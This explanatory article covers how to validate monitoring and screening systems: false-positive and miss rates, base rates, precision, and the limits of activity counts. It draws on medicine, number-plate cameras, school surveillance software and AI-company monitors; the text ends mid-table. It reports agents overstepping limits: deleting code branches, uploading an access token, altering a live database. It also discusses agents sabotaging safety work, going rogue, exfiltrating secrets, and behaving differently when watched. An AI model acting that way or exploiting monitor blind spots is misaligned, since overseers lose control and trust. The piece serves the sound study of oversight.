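# Validating monitoring and screening systems before deployment: error rates, activity counts and cost-benefit evidence

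## What monitors and screening systems do, and how their errors are counted

A screening system checks a whole population or stream of cases, most of them harmless, to pick out the few that need closer examination. Hospitals screen healthy people for early cancer, airports screen passengers and bags for weapons, and AI companies screen their models' conversations and actions for signs of harm. In AI, a system that reads activity and flags what looks harmful is usually called a monitor. Validating a screening system means finding out, before people rely on it, how often it flags harmless cases, how often it misses harmful ones, and whether using it makes anyone safer. Much of the vocabulary for describing these errors and benefits comes from medicine.

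The European Observatory on Health Systems and Policies' *Screening in Europe* (2006) defines medical screening as an active search for disease in people who presume they are healthy and whose doctors presume so too. Diagnosis begins when a patient comes in with a symptom, such as a lump or a cough, that gives the doctor a reason to suspect disease. According to the WHO Regional Office for Europe's *A short guide to cancer screening* (2022), programmes for people with symptoms examine roughly one person for every few thousand that a screening programme tests. Most people screened do not have cancer, so testing can harm them without any chance of benefit.

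The same distinction applies to AI work. An engineer who opens the log of an agent that has just deleted a database is diagnosing a case already under suspicion. A monitor that reads every session of the day, nearly all of them ordinary, is screening. Its flag is a reason to investigate but doesn't by itself establish that anything is wrong. According to the WHO guide, cancer screening is a pathway that runs from choosing whom to test, through testing and diagnosis, to treatment and the reporting of outcomes, and it works only if every part of the pathway does.

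### Two kinds of AI monitor

One kind guards against misuse by people. It is a classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories, and it checks what users ask and what the AI answers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses such classifiers to detect requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent version. The classifier reads the user's prompt, then checks the answer in the context of that prompt as the model writes it. To save computation, a lightweight classifier reads every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate classifier. In one version, about 10% of traffic reached the second stage. The first stage can tolerate many false alarms because its flag triggers a second check, not a refusal. The final system flagged 0.05% of production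 traffic.

The other kind watches AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own by running commands, editing files and calling other software. It looks for harmful actions by the agent, whether or not the user meant any harm. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents from the company's own use of its coding agent, Claude Code: the agent deleted remote branches of code after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and attempted changes to a live database. Anthropic attributes these to overeagerness. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) considers more serious risks. Agents inside AI companies may have access to model weights and to the pipelines that test models for safety, and an agent with goals of its own could sabotage that work. An agent monitor reads the transcript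 of a session, which contains the instructions, the agent's reasoning where it is visible, its actions and their results. Some monitors get only part of this. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose before its auto-mode classifier reads the transcript, so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action.

A company can run both kinds at once. *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's post on preparing its Astra model for release, describes layers of protection against cyber abuse that combine refusals trained into the model, classifiers around it, and detection after the fact. For its own training runs and internal agents, OpenAI has a multistage monitor that begins with activation classifiers, which inspect a model's internal activity rather than its text.

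What happens after a flag depends on when the monitor runs. A blocking monitor checks each action before it takes effect, and software responds to a flag immediately. In auto mode, a blocked command goes back to the agent with an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops and turns to a human. An offline monitor reviews actions that have already happened. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes the usual arrangement for agents inside AI companies, in which a monitor flags transcripts and human reviewers decide whether the flagged activity is concerning and how to respond. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) outlines a pipeline of this kind with an automated filter between the monitor and the reviewers. The reviewers receive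 some tens of cases a week. Where a delay is specified, cases reach them about half an hour after the session ends.

*ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) points out that a judge reading a finished record cannot prevent the harm recorded in it. A blocking monitor can prevent harm, but it has to decide quickly from an incomplete record, and every false alarm interrupts legitimate work.

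### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

Suppose a company's agents produce 100,000 transcripts, of which 100 contain something harmful. A monitor reads them all, flags 90 of the harmful ones and misses the other 10. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless ones, which makes 999 false alarms. Every transcript falls into one of four groups: harmful and flagged, harmful and missed, harmless and flagged, or harmless and not flagged.

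| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives, or misses) | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 (false positives, or false alarms) | 98,901 (true negatives) | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

All the usual measures are ratios of these numbers. Medicine, statistics and machine learning named them separately, which is why most have several names.

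| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (prevalence) | Harmful cases as a share of all cases | 100 / 100,000 = 0.1% |
| Detection rate (sensitivity, recall, true-positive rate) | Flagged harmful cases as a share of harmful cases | 90 / 100 = 90% |
| Miss rate (false-negative rate) | Unflagged harmful cases as a share of harmful cases | 10 / 100 = 10% |
| False-positive rate (one minus specificity) | Flagged harmless cases as a share of harmless cases | 999 / 99,900 = 1% |
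| Precision (positive predictive value) | Correct flags as a share of all flags | 90 / 1,089 = 8.3% |
| Accuracy | Correct verdicts as a share of all verdicts | 98,991 / 100,000 = 99.0% |

Detection rate and precision are easy to confuse because both have the 90 correct flags as their numerator. The detection rate divides them by the number of harmful cases, so a safety team can use it to see how much harm the monitor misses. Precision divides them by the total number of flags and is the share of flagged transcripts that a reviewer will find to be harmful. In this example, eleven in twelve flags are false even with a 1% false-positive rate, because the 1% applies to a very large number of harmless transcripts. Precision therefore depends on the base rate as well as on the monitor.

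Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, sounds impressive but is the least helpful measure, because a monitor can score well without catching any harm. This monitor gives the right verdict on 99% of transcripts, but one that never flags anything would score 99.9%, since it would be right about all 99,900 harmless transcripts and wrong about only the 100 harmful ones. The problem is milder when harm is more common, but it remains. Caldwell and colleagues assembled 4,897 actions by agents doing penetration testing (authorised attacks on a client's systems to find their weaknesses), on tasks designed to tempt the agents beyond what the client had allowed. About 7.7% of the actions were violations, so a judge that approved everything would be right 92.3% of the time.

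Caldwell and colleagues instead report precision, recall and F1, a single score that combines the first two (their harmonic mean) and ignores true negatives. The running example has an F1 of about 0.15. A score that low shows that something is wrong, but not whether the monitor misses too much or flags too much, and the two faults need different fixes.

All of these figures also depend on knowing which cases were harmful. That knowledge comes from a reference standard, an independent way of establishing the truth, which can be unreliable. In the *ScopeJudge* study, professional penetration testers labelled the actions, and their agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *ScopeJudge* uses an F1 of 0.78 as the level experts reach when measured against one another; the best AI judge scored 0.66. Some of the errors counted against a monitor in such a test will be cases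 on which the experts themselves would have disagreed.

A false-positive rate also depends on whether errors are counted per action or per transcript. Anthropic reports a false-positive rate of 0.4% per action for auto mode. If errors were independent, an agent that submitted 200 harmless actions to the classifier in each session would have at least one blocked in about 55% of sessions.

### Thresholds and the ROC curve

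Most monitors produce a score, and someone chooses the threshold above which a case is flagged. A lower threshold catches more harm but raises more false alarms. The middle row below is the running example, and the other two are invented to show how the same monitor might perform at other thresholds.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Harmful transcripts caught | False alarms | Precision |
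|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 0.1% | 60 | 100 | 37.5% |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| Low | 97% | 5% | 97 | 4,995 | 1.9% |

The monitor's ability to tell harmful cases from harmless ones is the same in every row. Statisticians show that ability separately from the choice of threshold by plotting the detection rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold, which gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that the monitor flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where it flags everything. A monitor that flagged cases at random would trace the diagonal, since flagging 5% of all cases would catch 5% of the harmful ones. A monitor is better the further its curve bows towards the top left corner.

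The area under the curve summarizes it in one number, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. This number can mislead when harm is rare, because most of the area lies at false-positive rates too high to use. In the running example, a false-positive rate of 10% would produce 9,990 false alarms, while the monitor could catch at most 100 harmful transcripts. Two monitors with equal areas can differ a great deal at the far left of the curve, where false-positive rates are low enough to be usable.

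A common way to choose a threshold is to set the highest tolerable false-positive rate first and then accept the detection rate that results. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which introduced Anthropic's misuse classifiers, tested combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most attacks while false positives stayed under set limits. One limit allowed false positives to rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on a collection of multi-turn conversations. On 5,000 conversations sampled from live traffic, refusals then rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

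If a monitor answers only yes or no, its instructions can determine how readily it flags, as a threshold does for a monitor that gives scores. Auto mode's first stage is instructed to err on the side of blocking. Its second stage reads the same input, with only the final instruction changed to ask for careful reasoning. It reviews only what the first stage flagged, so it can remove false positives but cannot catch anything the first stage missed. The first stage alone had a false-positive rate of 8.5% on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, and it missed 6.6% of 52 real cases of overeager behaviour. With both stages, the false-positive rate fell to 0.4% and the miss rate rose to 17%. In the running example of 100,000 transcripts, adding the second stage would remove some 8,100 false alarms and add about ten misses. The 17% miss rate is less certain than the false-positive rate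 because it comes from nine misses in 52 cases, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%.

### Why a detection rate needs its false-positive rate

A detection rate cannot be interpreted without the false-positive rate, because a system that flags everything detects 100% of misconduct. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) tested fraud detection for agents that spend money. A general-purpose language model acting as judge caught 26% of the misconduct visible in the agents' reasoning, while Srivastava and Paul's own pattern-matching detector caught 20%. However, the language model also flagged 13.3% of honest sessions, and the pattern matcher flagged none. Srivastava and Paul decline to call either preferable without knowing what each type of error costs. Their full set of detectors flagged 3% of the sessions in which a seller overcharged and 6.5% of the honest ones, so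 a flag from it was no sign of overcharging.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares how often human testers and auto mode stop dangerous commands, but gives no false-positive rate for either. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, in each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Users approve 97% of permission requests in ordinary use, so they can hardly be refusing many harmless ones. The earlier engineering post put auto mode's false-positive rate at 0.4%, but Anthropic has since altered the classifier, and the rate may have changed. Auto mode is probably better than inattentive humans at detecting dangerous commands, since a general readiness to block would have to be enormous to produce a gap of 75 points. However,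 the experiment as reported does not establish how many more harmless commands auto mode blocks as a result.

Reporting both rates also helps distinguish a better monitor from one that is only stricter or more lenient. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests monitors that decide whether a user needs to hear about a decision an agent made, using 50 samples that warrant disclosure and 50 that do not from each of its test sets. Its evidence-grounded method raised the detection rate in all nine combinations of monitor and test set and lowered the false-positive rate in eight. Changing a threshold could not improve both rates, because it moves them in the same direction. However, with only 50 samples that do not warrant disclosure, a single false alarm produces a 2% false-positive rate, so the test is too small to confirm a rate as low as the 1% in the running example.

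### What validation has to establish

Validation must answer three questions. The first is whether the system detects the harm it is meant to detect in the conditions where people will use it, which properly paired error rates can answer. The second is whether detection prevents harm. An offline monitor can correctly flag a theft of model weights too late to prevent it, just as finding a cancer early helps only where early treatment changes the outcome. The third is whether the system is worth its cost, including the cost of its false alarms. On this question, the WHO guide cites Raffle and Gray's 2007 book on screening, which holds that "all screening programmes do harm", that some also do good, and that only some of those do more good than harm at a reasonable cost.

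## Why activity counts do not show detection accuracy

Most figures that organizations publish about their screening systems are activity counts, such as number plates read, alerts sent, accounts closed and arrests made. US airports that stationed officers to watch for suspicious behaviour also counted referrals and arrests. Software logs this activity as it runs, so the counts take almost no effort to produce. Error rates take more work because someone has to find out which cases were harmful, including those the system never flagged.

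Published figures mix four kinds of number. Inputs are the cases a system examined. Outputs are the flags it raised and the bans or reports that followed. Accuracy means the detection rate and the false-positive rate. Outcomes are changes in the world, such as a recovered car or a prevented attack.

*Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026), by the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General, reports that the police department's cameras read number plates 210,568,103 times in August and September 2025 (an input). The cameras inside patrol cars raised 50,183 alerts by matching plates against a hotlist of stolen and wanted vehicles (an output). Officers acting on those alerts recovered 337 stolen vehicles and made 74 arrests (outcomes). These numbers cannot give a detection rate, because that also requires the number of listed vehicles that passed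 a camera without setting off an alert, which a log of alerts cannot contain.

### One count, many possible monitors

The number of flags depends on how many cases the monitor reads (N), the base rate, the detection rate and the false-positive rate:

flags = N × [base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate]

The first product in the brackets is the share of all cases that are harmful and flagged, and the second is the share that are harmless and flagged. For the running example of 100,000 transcripts, the formula gives 100,000 × [0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01] = 1,089 flags, of which 90 are correct and 999 are false alarms.

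A monitor that detects no harmful transcripts could also raise 1,089 flags, by wrongly flagging 1.09% of the 99,900 harmless ones. A flawless monitor would raise the same number if 1,089 of the transcripts were harmful. Someone who knows only how many transcripts the monitor read and flagged cannot work out its detection rate, its false-positive rate or the number of harmful transcripts, because they have one equation with three unknowns.

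Checking the flags shows how many are correct, but not what share of all harmful transcripts the monitor catches. If reviewers confirm 90 of the 1,089 flags, the monitor clearly detects some harmful transcripts, and its precision is 8.3%. But those 90 could be 90% of 100 harmful transcripts or 9% of 1,000, so the detection rate remains unknown until someone estimates the base rate by other means.

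A rise in flags is just as hard to interpret. In this table, each row after the first has twice as many flags as the running example.

| What changed | Transcripts read | Harmful transcripts | Harmful and flagged | False alarms | Flags counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100,000 | 100 | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Traffic doubled | 200,000 | 200 | 180 | 1,998 | 2,178 |
| Harm rose thirteenfold | 100,000 | 1,323 | 1,191 | 987 | 2,178 |
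| The threshold fell | 100,000 | 100 | 92 | 2,086 | 2,178 |
| The software logged every flag twice | 100,000 | 100 | 90 | 999 | 2,178 |

Most flags are false alarms, so the number of harmful transcripts would have to increase many times over to double the number of flags. If harmful transcripts doubled from 100 to 200, flags would rise by only about 8%, to 1,178. An 8% increase in traffic would raise the number of flags by the same amount.

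### Number-plate cameras

A number-plate reader photographs passing vehicles, converts each plate to text and raises an alert if the text matches an entry on a hotlist. Flock Safety supplies such cameras to many American towns. In Roseville, California, police checked 1,427 alerts for stolen or felony vehicles and found that 1,011 (71%) were misreads and 416 (29%) were correct matches. The 29% is a precision figure, meaning the share of alerts that were correct.

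The cameras did not necessarily misread 71% of plates. Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right* contrasts the result with Flock's claims of 93% to 99% accuracy. Both could be true if Flock's claims refer to all plates read, because so few passing cars are on the hotlist that a small share of misreads can cause more false alerts than there are genuine matches. The 71% also excludes wanted vehicles that the cameras missed. Jalopnik reports that there were some, but nobody has published how many.

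In the precision figure, a "correct match" means that the camera read the plate properly, but the hotlist may be out of date. In the Los Angeles review, officers confirmed 161 alerts as accurate reads of vehicles that turned out not to be stolen. Sims, in *One California town found Flock's license plate cameras were wrong*, describes these as 161 innocent people pulled over, although the review counts alerts, not stops. If Roseville's hotlist had the same problem, fewer than 29% of its alerts concerned cars that police had reason to look for. Sims also reports that Flock blames the low precision on Roseville's decision to photograph vehicles only from behind, to avoid recording drivers' faces. Precision may therefore be higher elsewhere, but a town would have to check its own alerts to know.

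Oakland, also in California, reports far larger activity counts but less information about accuracy. The police department's annual report, published in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2026), gives these totals for the Flock cameras it began using in July 2024.

| | July–December 2024 | All of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Plate reads | 188,964,975 | 638,747,333 |
| Alerts from official hotlists | 212,625 | 657,345 |
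| Alerts from Oakland police's own lists | 5,799 | 111,587 |
| Alerts from other agencies' lists | 28,600 | 330,905 |
| All alerts | 247,024 | 1,099,837 |
| Alerts per 1,000 reads | 1.31 | 1.72 |

Alerts rose about four-and-a-half-fold. Much of that increase comes from comparing twelve months with six and from reads more than tripling. Alerts from official hotlists fell slightly, from 1.13 to 1.03 per 1,000 reads. Alerts from lists that police forces compile themselves rose from 0.18 to 0.69 per 1,000 reads, which accounts for the whole increase in the alert rate. None of these figures show whether the alerts were correct. The report gives no misread rate, so Oakland's 1.1 million is only a count.

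More than 620,000 of those alerts were for stolen plates. The department keeps notifications for stolen plates and stolen vehicles switched off because it has too few officers to respond, so more than half of the year's alerts were ones it had already decided not to act on. Officers made 162 arrests with the system's help, or one for about every 6,800 alerts. That ratio does not measure precision either, because an alert that nobody follows up may still be correct.

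Repeated counting inflates the totals further. The Los Angeles alerts came from only 5,911 different plates, an average of more than eight alerts each. When several patrol cars went to the same scene, each car's camera could raise an alert for the same vehicle. Input counts also depend on whether repeats are included. For one 30-day period, Flock Safety's *Oakland CA PD*, a public dashboard, listed 1,450,058 vehicles detected, while the police report implies an average of 53 million reads a month in 2025. The dashboard presumably counts each vehicle once, however often it passes. Its 92,964 hotlist hits in the same period are 6.4% of vehicles detected but less than 0.2% of an average month's reads, so the apparent alert rate varies more than thirtyfold depending on the denominator.

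Even outcome counts can be poor evidence if they are recorded carelessly. The software in Los Angeles patrol cars enters "no action taken" whenever an officer selects nothing, and officers at the same stop can enter different results. The Inspector General checked the arrests against body-camera footage, but warned that the data were not a complete or accurate measure of what officers did.

### School monitoring software

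Thousands of American school districts use software that scans what pupils write on school accounts and devices and alerts staff to signs of violence or self-harm. Lurye (2025), in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, reports an Associated Press analysis of one such product, Gaggle, in Lawrence, Kansas. The district received more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including more than 200 set off by homework. Precision was therefore a little over a third, taking the officials' judgement as the reference standard. The officials also say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. None of these figures shows how many pupils in danger wrote something that Gaggle missed.

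Polk County in Florida supplied only counts. Its school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, and 72 led to involuntary hospitalization under a state law on mental health emergencies. That is about 14% of alerts, but it does not measure precision, because a hospitalization is adults' response to an alert and not independent proof that the alert was right. Some of the 72 may have been mistakes, and some of the other alerts may have led to help that did not require hospitalization.

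The two districts' totals are not comparable either. Lawrence received alerts at more than ten times Polk County's annual rate, although Polk County has more than 100,000 pupils. The difference may come from what each district counts as an alert or from the software's settings, which Lawrence later changed to reduce false alarms. According to Lurye, software companies closely guard their false-alert rates, so the public can learn them only where schools keep their own records.

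### What AI companies publish

AI companies report misuse mainly through transparency pages, which give totals for bans and reports, and threat reports, which describe individual operations. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2025) reported that it banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024, received 36,000 appeals and overturned 1,500 bans. Anthropic reported 690,000 bans, 35,000 appeals and 1,000 overturned bans for the first half of 2025, and 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 overturned bans for the second half. The latest total, from Anthropic (2026), is 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous half-year.

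The pages for 2025 give no error rate. Anthropic reversed 1,700 of its 1.45 million bans on appeal, or about 0.12%, but users appealed fewer than 4% of bans. About 3% of appeals succeeded, and if the bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as those that somebody did, some 47,000 bans would have been wrong. I don't think either number is a reliable estimate, because a fraudster with hundreds of accounts has little reason to appeal, and an innocent user may simply move to a competitor. Anthropic could measure the precision of its bans by reviewing a random sample of them again, but that would not show how many accounts it should have banned and did not.

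Totals can also change because a company changes what it counts or how it looks for violations. In August 2025, Anthropic described bans as a response to violations of its Usage Policy. By January 2026, its description also included breaches of its terms of service and its rules on supported regions. If the count expanded to match, some of the rise in bans from 690,000 to 1.45 million comes from counting more kinds of violations.

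Anthropic's reports of child sexual abuse material are a clearer case. The company sent 613 items to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse for such reports, in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second. Its page for the first period describes hash matching, which compares uploaded files with digital fingerprints of known material, and its page for the second also describes classifiers, which can recognize uncatalogued material. The added classifiers could explain the eightfold rise even if what users upload did not change.

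OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,226 items reported to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, about 25 times Anthropic's latest figure above, which covers the preceding half-year. This difference does not show that OpenAI's detection is more accurate, because the two companies differ in how many users they have and what those users can upload. Either company could also be missing most of the material on its service.

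Threat reports describe fewer cases in more detail. OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and its 2025 report (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) and *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) both present case studies. In one from the June report, a group of accounts used invented personas to encourage an influencer's criticism of the United States. These case studies help other companies recognize the same methods. However, they cover only operations that someone has already found, so even a large number of them cannot establish a miss rate.

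A count of disrupted operations can also include some that the automated monitor did not detect. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian group that used ChatGPT for investment and romance scams. The company began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp. In a report on its services in the EU in 2024, OpenAI also describes human investigators who search for fraud and tools that outsiders can use to report content. The total number of disrupted operations reflects the whole enforcement effort, so it does not show what share the automated monitor detected.

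Counts of agent sessions can be misread in the same way. A company that searches its past agent transcripts, as Anthropic has done, can report how many it read and how many incidents it found. Three incidents in a million sessions might mean that agents almost never misbehave, or that the search misses almost all misbehavior. Companies can distinguish between the two by measuring error rates, as Anthropic did for auto mode when it published a false-positive rate and a miss rate.

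### Legal duties to report error rates

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online intermediaries, apart from small firms, to report on their content moderation at least once a year. Companies that use automated moderation must include indicators of its accuracy and possible rate of error, but the article does not define that rate. In the running example, 92% of the transcripts the monitor flags are harmless, it flags 1% of all harmless transcripts, and it misses 10% of harmful ones. A company could report any of these as its error rate, and the figures from two companies that chose different ones would not be comparable.

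The EU adopted Regulation 2021/1232 as a temporary exemption from its privacy rules so that email and messaging providers could voluntarily scan for child sexual abuse material. Providers had to publish the number and ratio of false positives for each technology, the error rate they achieved and the steps they took to limit it, but not the share of abuse material they missed. In December 2023 the European Commission reported that the data were insufficient to judge definitively whether the regulation was proportionate. Providers had supplied uneven information that was hard to compare. This suggests that a duty to report errors is of limited use unless providers define and measure them in the same way.

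The DSA fits AI services imperfectly. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some aspects of Claude.ai, and the company says the EU's standard templates do not always suit such a service. The figures are in the completed templates rather than the written overview. OpenAI's *Transparency Report 2025* also combines standard templates with a written account, which includes a section on automated tools and safeguards.

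On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which puts it under the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). According to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. Services in that tier must report every six months, instead of every year, on how they moderate what users post or share. This duty probably does not cover a monitor that watches a company's own agents.

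### What counts are good for

Activity counts are the right evidence about workload. Oakland's totals show that the police could not answer every alert, but not whether the alerts are accurate. Anyone planning a review team first needs to know the number of flags per day.

Activity counts also help establish coverage, the share of relevant activity that the monitor scans. If a company's agents ran a million sessions, the monitor scanned 600,000, and harm was spread evenly, even a perfect detector would have missed about 40% of the harmful sessions. The number scanned is useful only alongside the total, which companies publish less often.

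A sudden change in a count is a reason to look for its cause. The rise in Anthropic's bans from 1.45 million to 11.4 million could reflect a wave of automated sign-ups, a new detector, a wider definition or several of these together. A sudden fall also needs explaining, because a broken data feed and a fall in misuse can both lower the total.

A count of flags can set an upper limit on the false-positive rate, because false alarms cannot outnumber flags. In the running example, the rate cannot exceed 1,089 / 99,900, or 1.09%. Anthropic's newer misuse classifiers flag 0.05% of production traffic, so as long as harmful requests are rare, the classifiers' false-positive rate on that traffic cannot be much above 0.05%. The count sets no such limit on the miss rate, because a monitor that raises few flags may miss much of what it is meant to catch.

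A confirmed catch shows that the cameras can help police, but not how often they do. Oakland officers responding to a camera alert for a vehicle linked to a shooting in nearby Berkeley followed it with a helicopter, detained two people and found three guns. A police department that chooses which successes to publish will always have some to report, even if the cameras rarely help.

### Whether few catches prove deterrence

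Defenders of a monitoring system that catches little sometimes argue that it deters people from offending. Local News Matters reports that an Oakland police lieutenant made this argument to the city council. He called deterrence a primary objective of the cameras and cited a significant drop in homicides and carjackings, along with 98 arrests since July 2024.

A system that deters people would catch fewer of them, but a low number of catches doesn't show that deterrence worked. The number of confirmed catches equals the number of transcripts × base rate × detection rate, so a low number has at least three possible explanations. The monitor may have lowered the base rate through deterrence, the base rate may have been low all along, or the detection rate may be poor. Nine catches among 100,000 transcripts could come from ten harmful transcripts and a 90% detection rate, or from 100 harmful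 transcripts and a 9% detection rate. If supporters treat many catches as proof of detection and few catches as proof of deterrence, no result could count against the system.

The fall in crime is better evidence than the low number of catches because it bears directly on the base rate. But homicides fell across much of the United States in the same period, so some of Oakland's decline would probably have happened without the cameras. The city also chose the 290 camera sites from maps of where crime was concentrated, and put the cameras on the main routes in and out. When places are chosen because crime there is unusually high, crime tends to fall afterwards even if nobody does anything, since part of any peak is due to chance.

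To test for deterrence, researchers would compare crime near the cameras with crime in similar areas without them, before and after installation, and check whether offenders had moved elsewhere. In the strongest design, they would install the cameras in a random order and use the areas still waiting as the comparison. If the cameras deter carjackings, these should fall first in the areas that get cameras first. Crimes that a plate reader could hardly affect, such as assaults inside homes, should not follow this pattern.

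To test whether monitoring deters misuse of an AI service, the company would need to measure misuse without relying on the monitor's flags, for example by having independent reviewers check a random sample of conversations. It could then tell some randomly chosen users about the monitoring before others and see whether misuse fell among those who knew. Even if misuse did fall, those users might only have taken their requests to a competitor. An AI agent can be deterred only if it behaves differently when it expects to be watched, and in that case a clean record from monitored sessions is weak evidence of how it behaves in unmonitored ones.

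## Base rates and the share of alarms that are false

A company that has measured only its monitor's error rates does not know what share of its flags will be correct, because that share, called precision, also depends on the base rate of harm. If harm is rare enough, almost all of the flags will be false alarms even when the error rates are low.

### Bayes' rule

In the running example, where 100 of 100,000 transcripts are harmful, 8.3% of the monitor's flags are correct. If only 10 transcripts were harmful, the same monitor would catch 9 of them and still flag 1% of the 99,990 harmless ones, raising about 1,000 false alarms. Its precision would fall to 0.9% (9 correct flags out of 1,009), even though its error rates had not changed.

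| Harmful transcripts in 100,000 | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 990 | 47.6% |
| 100 | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 | 0.9 (on average) | 1,000 | 0.09% |

Nearly all the transcripts in every row are harmless, so the number of false alarms barely changes. The number of harmful transcripts caught falls in proportion to the number present.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the same results for any set of rates:

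precision = (base rate × detection rate) / [base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate]

The numerator is the share of all cases that are correctly flagged, and the denominator is the share that are flagged at all. In the original example, this gives 0.0009 / 0.01089, so 8.3% of flags are correct.

The rule is simpler in odds. Before any flag, the odds that a transcript is harmful are 100 to 99,900, or 1 to 999. A flag multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate. Here the ratio is 90% / 1% = 90, so the odds after a flag are 90 to 999, a probability of 8.3%, as before. For half of this monitor's flags to be correct, the odds before a flag would have to be 1 to 90, a base rate of about 1.1%.

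When harm is rare, reducing false positives raises precision far more than catching more harm does. If the monitor caught all 100 harmful transcripts, its precision would rise only from 8.3% to 9.1%. Halving its false-positive rate would raise precision to 15.3%.

### Searching for spies with a polygraph

A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses, which an examiner uses to infer whether someone is lying. The US Department of Energy has used it to screen employees for spies. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, the National Research Council (2003) calculated the results of screening a hypothetical 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, at two different thresholds. The calculation assumes an accuracy index (the area under the ROC curve) of 0.90.

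| | Sensitive threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Precision | 0.5% | 4.9% |

At the sensitive threshold, 200 loyal employees come under suspicion for every spy. At the strict threshold, nearly all of those employees avoid suspicion, but so do eight of the ten spies.

Passing the polygraph at the strict threshold only slightly lowers the chance that an employee is a spy, from one in 1,000 to about one in 1,245. The Council warned that overconfidence in the polygraph could lead agencies to relax their other security measures.

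Real screening would probably perform worse than the table shows. The 57 polygraph accuracy studies the Council drew on all concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes. An examiner asking about a known event can ask a precise question, but a screening examiner has to ask a generic one, such as whether the employee has ever revealed classified information. The Council concluded that polygraphs were not accurate enough to justify relying on them to screen federal employees.

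### The precision of AI monitors

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on transcripts of coding agents, some of which go rogue partway through, for example by sending out secrets or installing a back door. The best monitor overall, the language model GPT-4.1 mini, judged each step before the agent carried it out. It flagged 95.4% of the rogue transcripts and 5.6% of the clean ones. Half of the 216 transcripts were rogue, so about 103 of its 109 flags were correct. Felicia and colleagues recalculated precision for an 8.1% base rate and got 60%. At the running example's base rate of 0.1%, the same error rates give a precision of 1.7%, or about 59 false alarms for each correct flag.

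The 60% precision estimate is itself uncertain because it rests on six false alarms among 108 clean transcripts, which is compatible with a true false-positive rate from about 2.6% to 11.6%. Precision at the 8.1% base rate could therefore be between roughly 42% and 77%.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) gives monitors a harder task. They see only the innocent-looking steps that precede an unethical act and must predict whether the act will follow. At an assumed base rate of 8%, no model in the paper had both a miss rate of at most 25% and a precision of at least 70%. GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms in the test, which gave it a precision of 100%, but it missed 30.8% of the unethical cases. Even if it had judged 1,000 harmless cases without a mistake, its true false-positive rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%, and its precision at a 0.1% base rate could then be as low as 19%.

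*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) evaluates AI tools that check scientific papers for invented or garbled citations. Claude Opus 4.7's precision falls from 71.6% when 30% of citations are faulty to 10.7% when 2% are faulty and 2.9% when 0.5% are faulty.

The table below compares monitors from all three benchmarks at the same base rate. The last column applies Bayes' rule to each monitor's error rates. These are the published rates, except for Gemma's false-positive rate, which is calculated from its published precision.

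| Monitor and task | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision at the benchmark's base rate | Precision at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, rogue coding agents | 95.4% | 5.6% | 60% (at 8.1%) | 1.7% |
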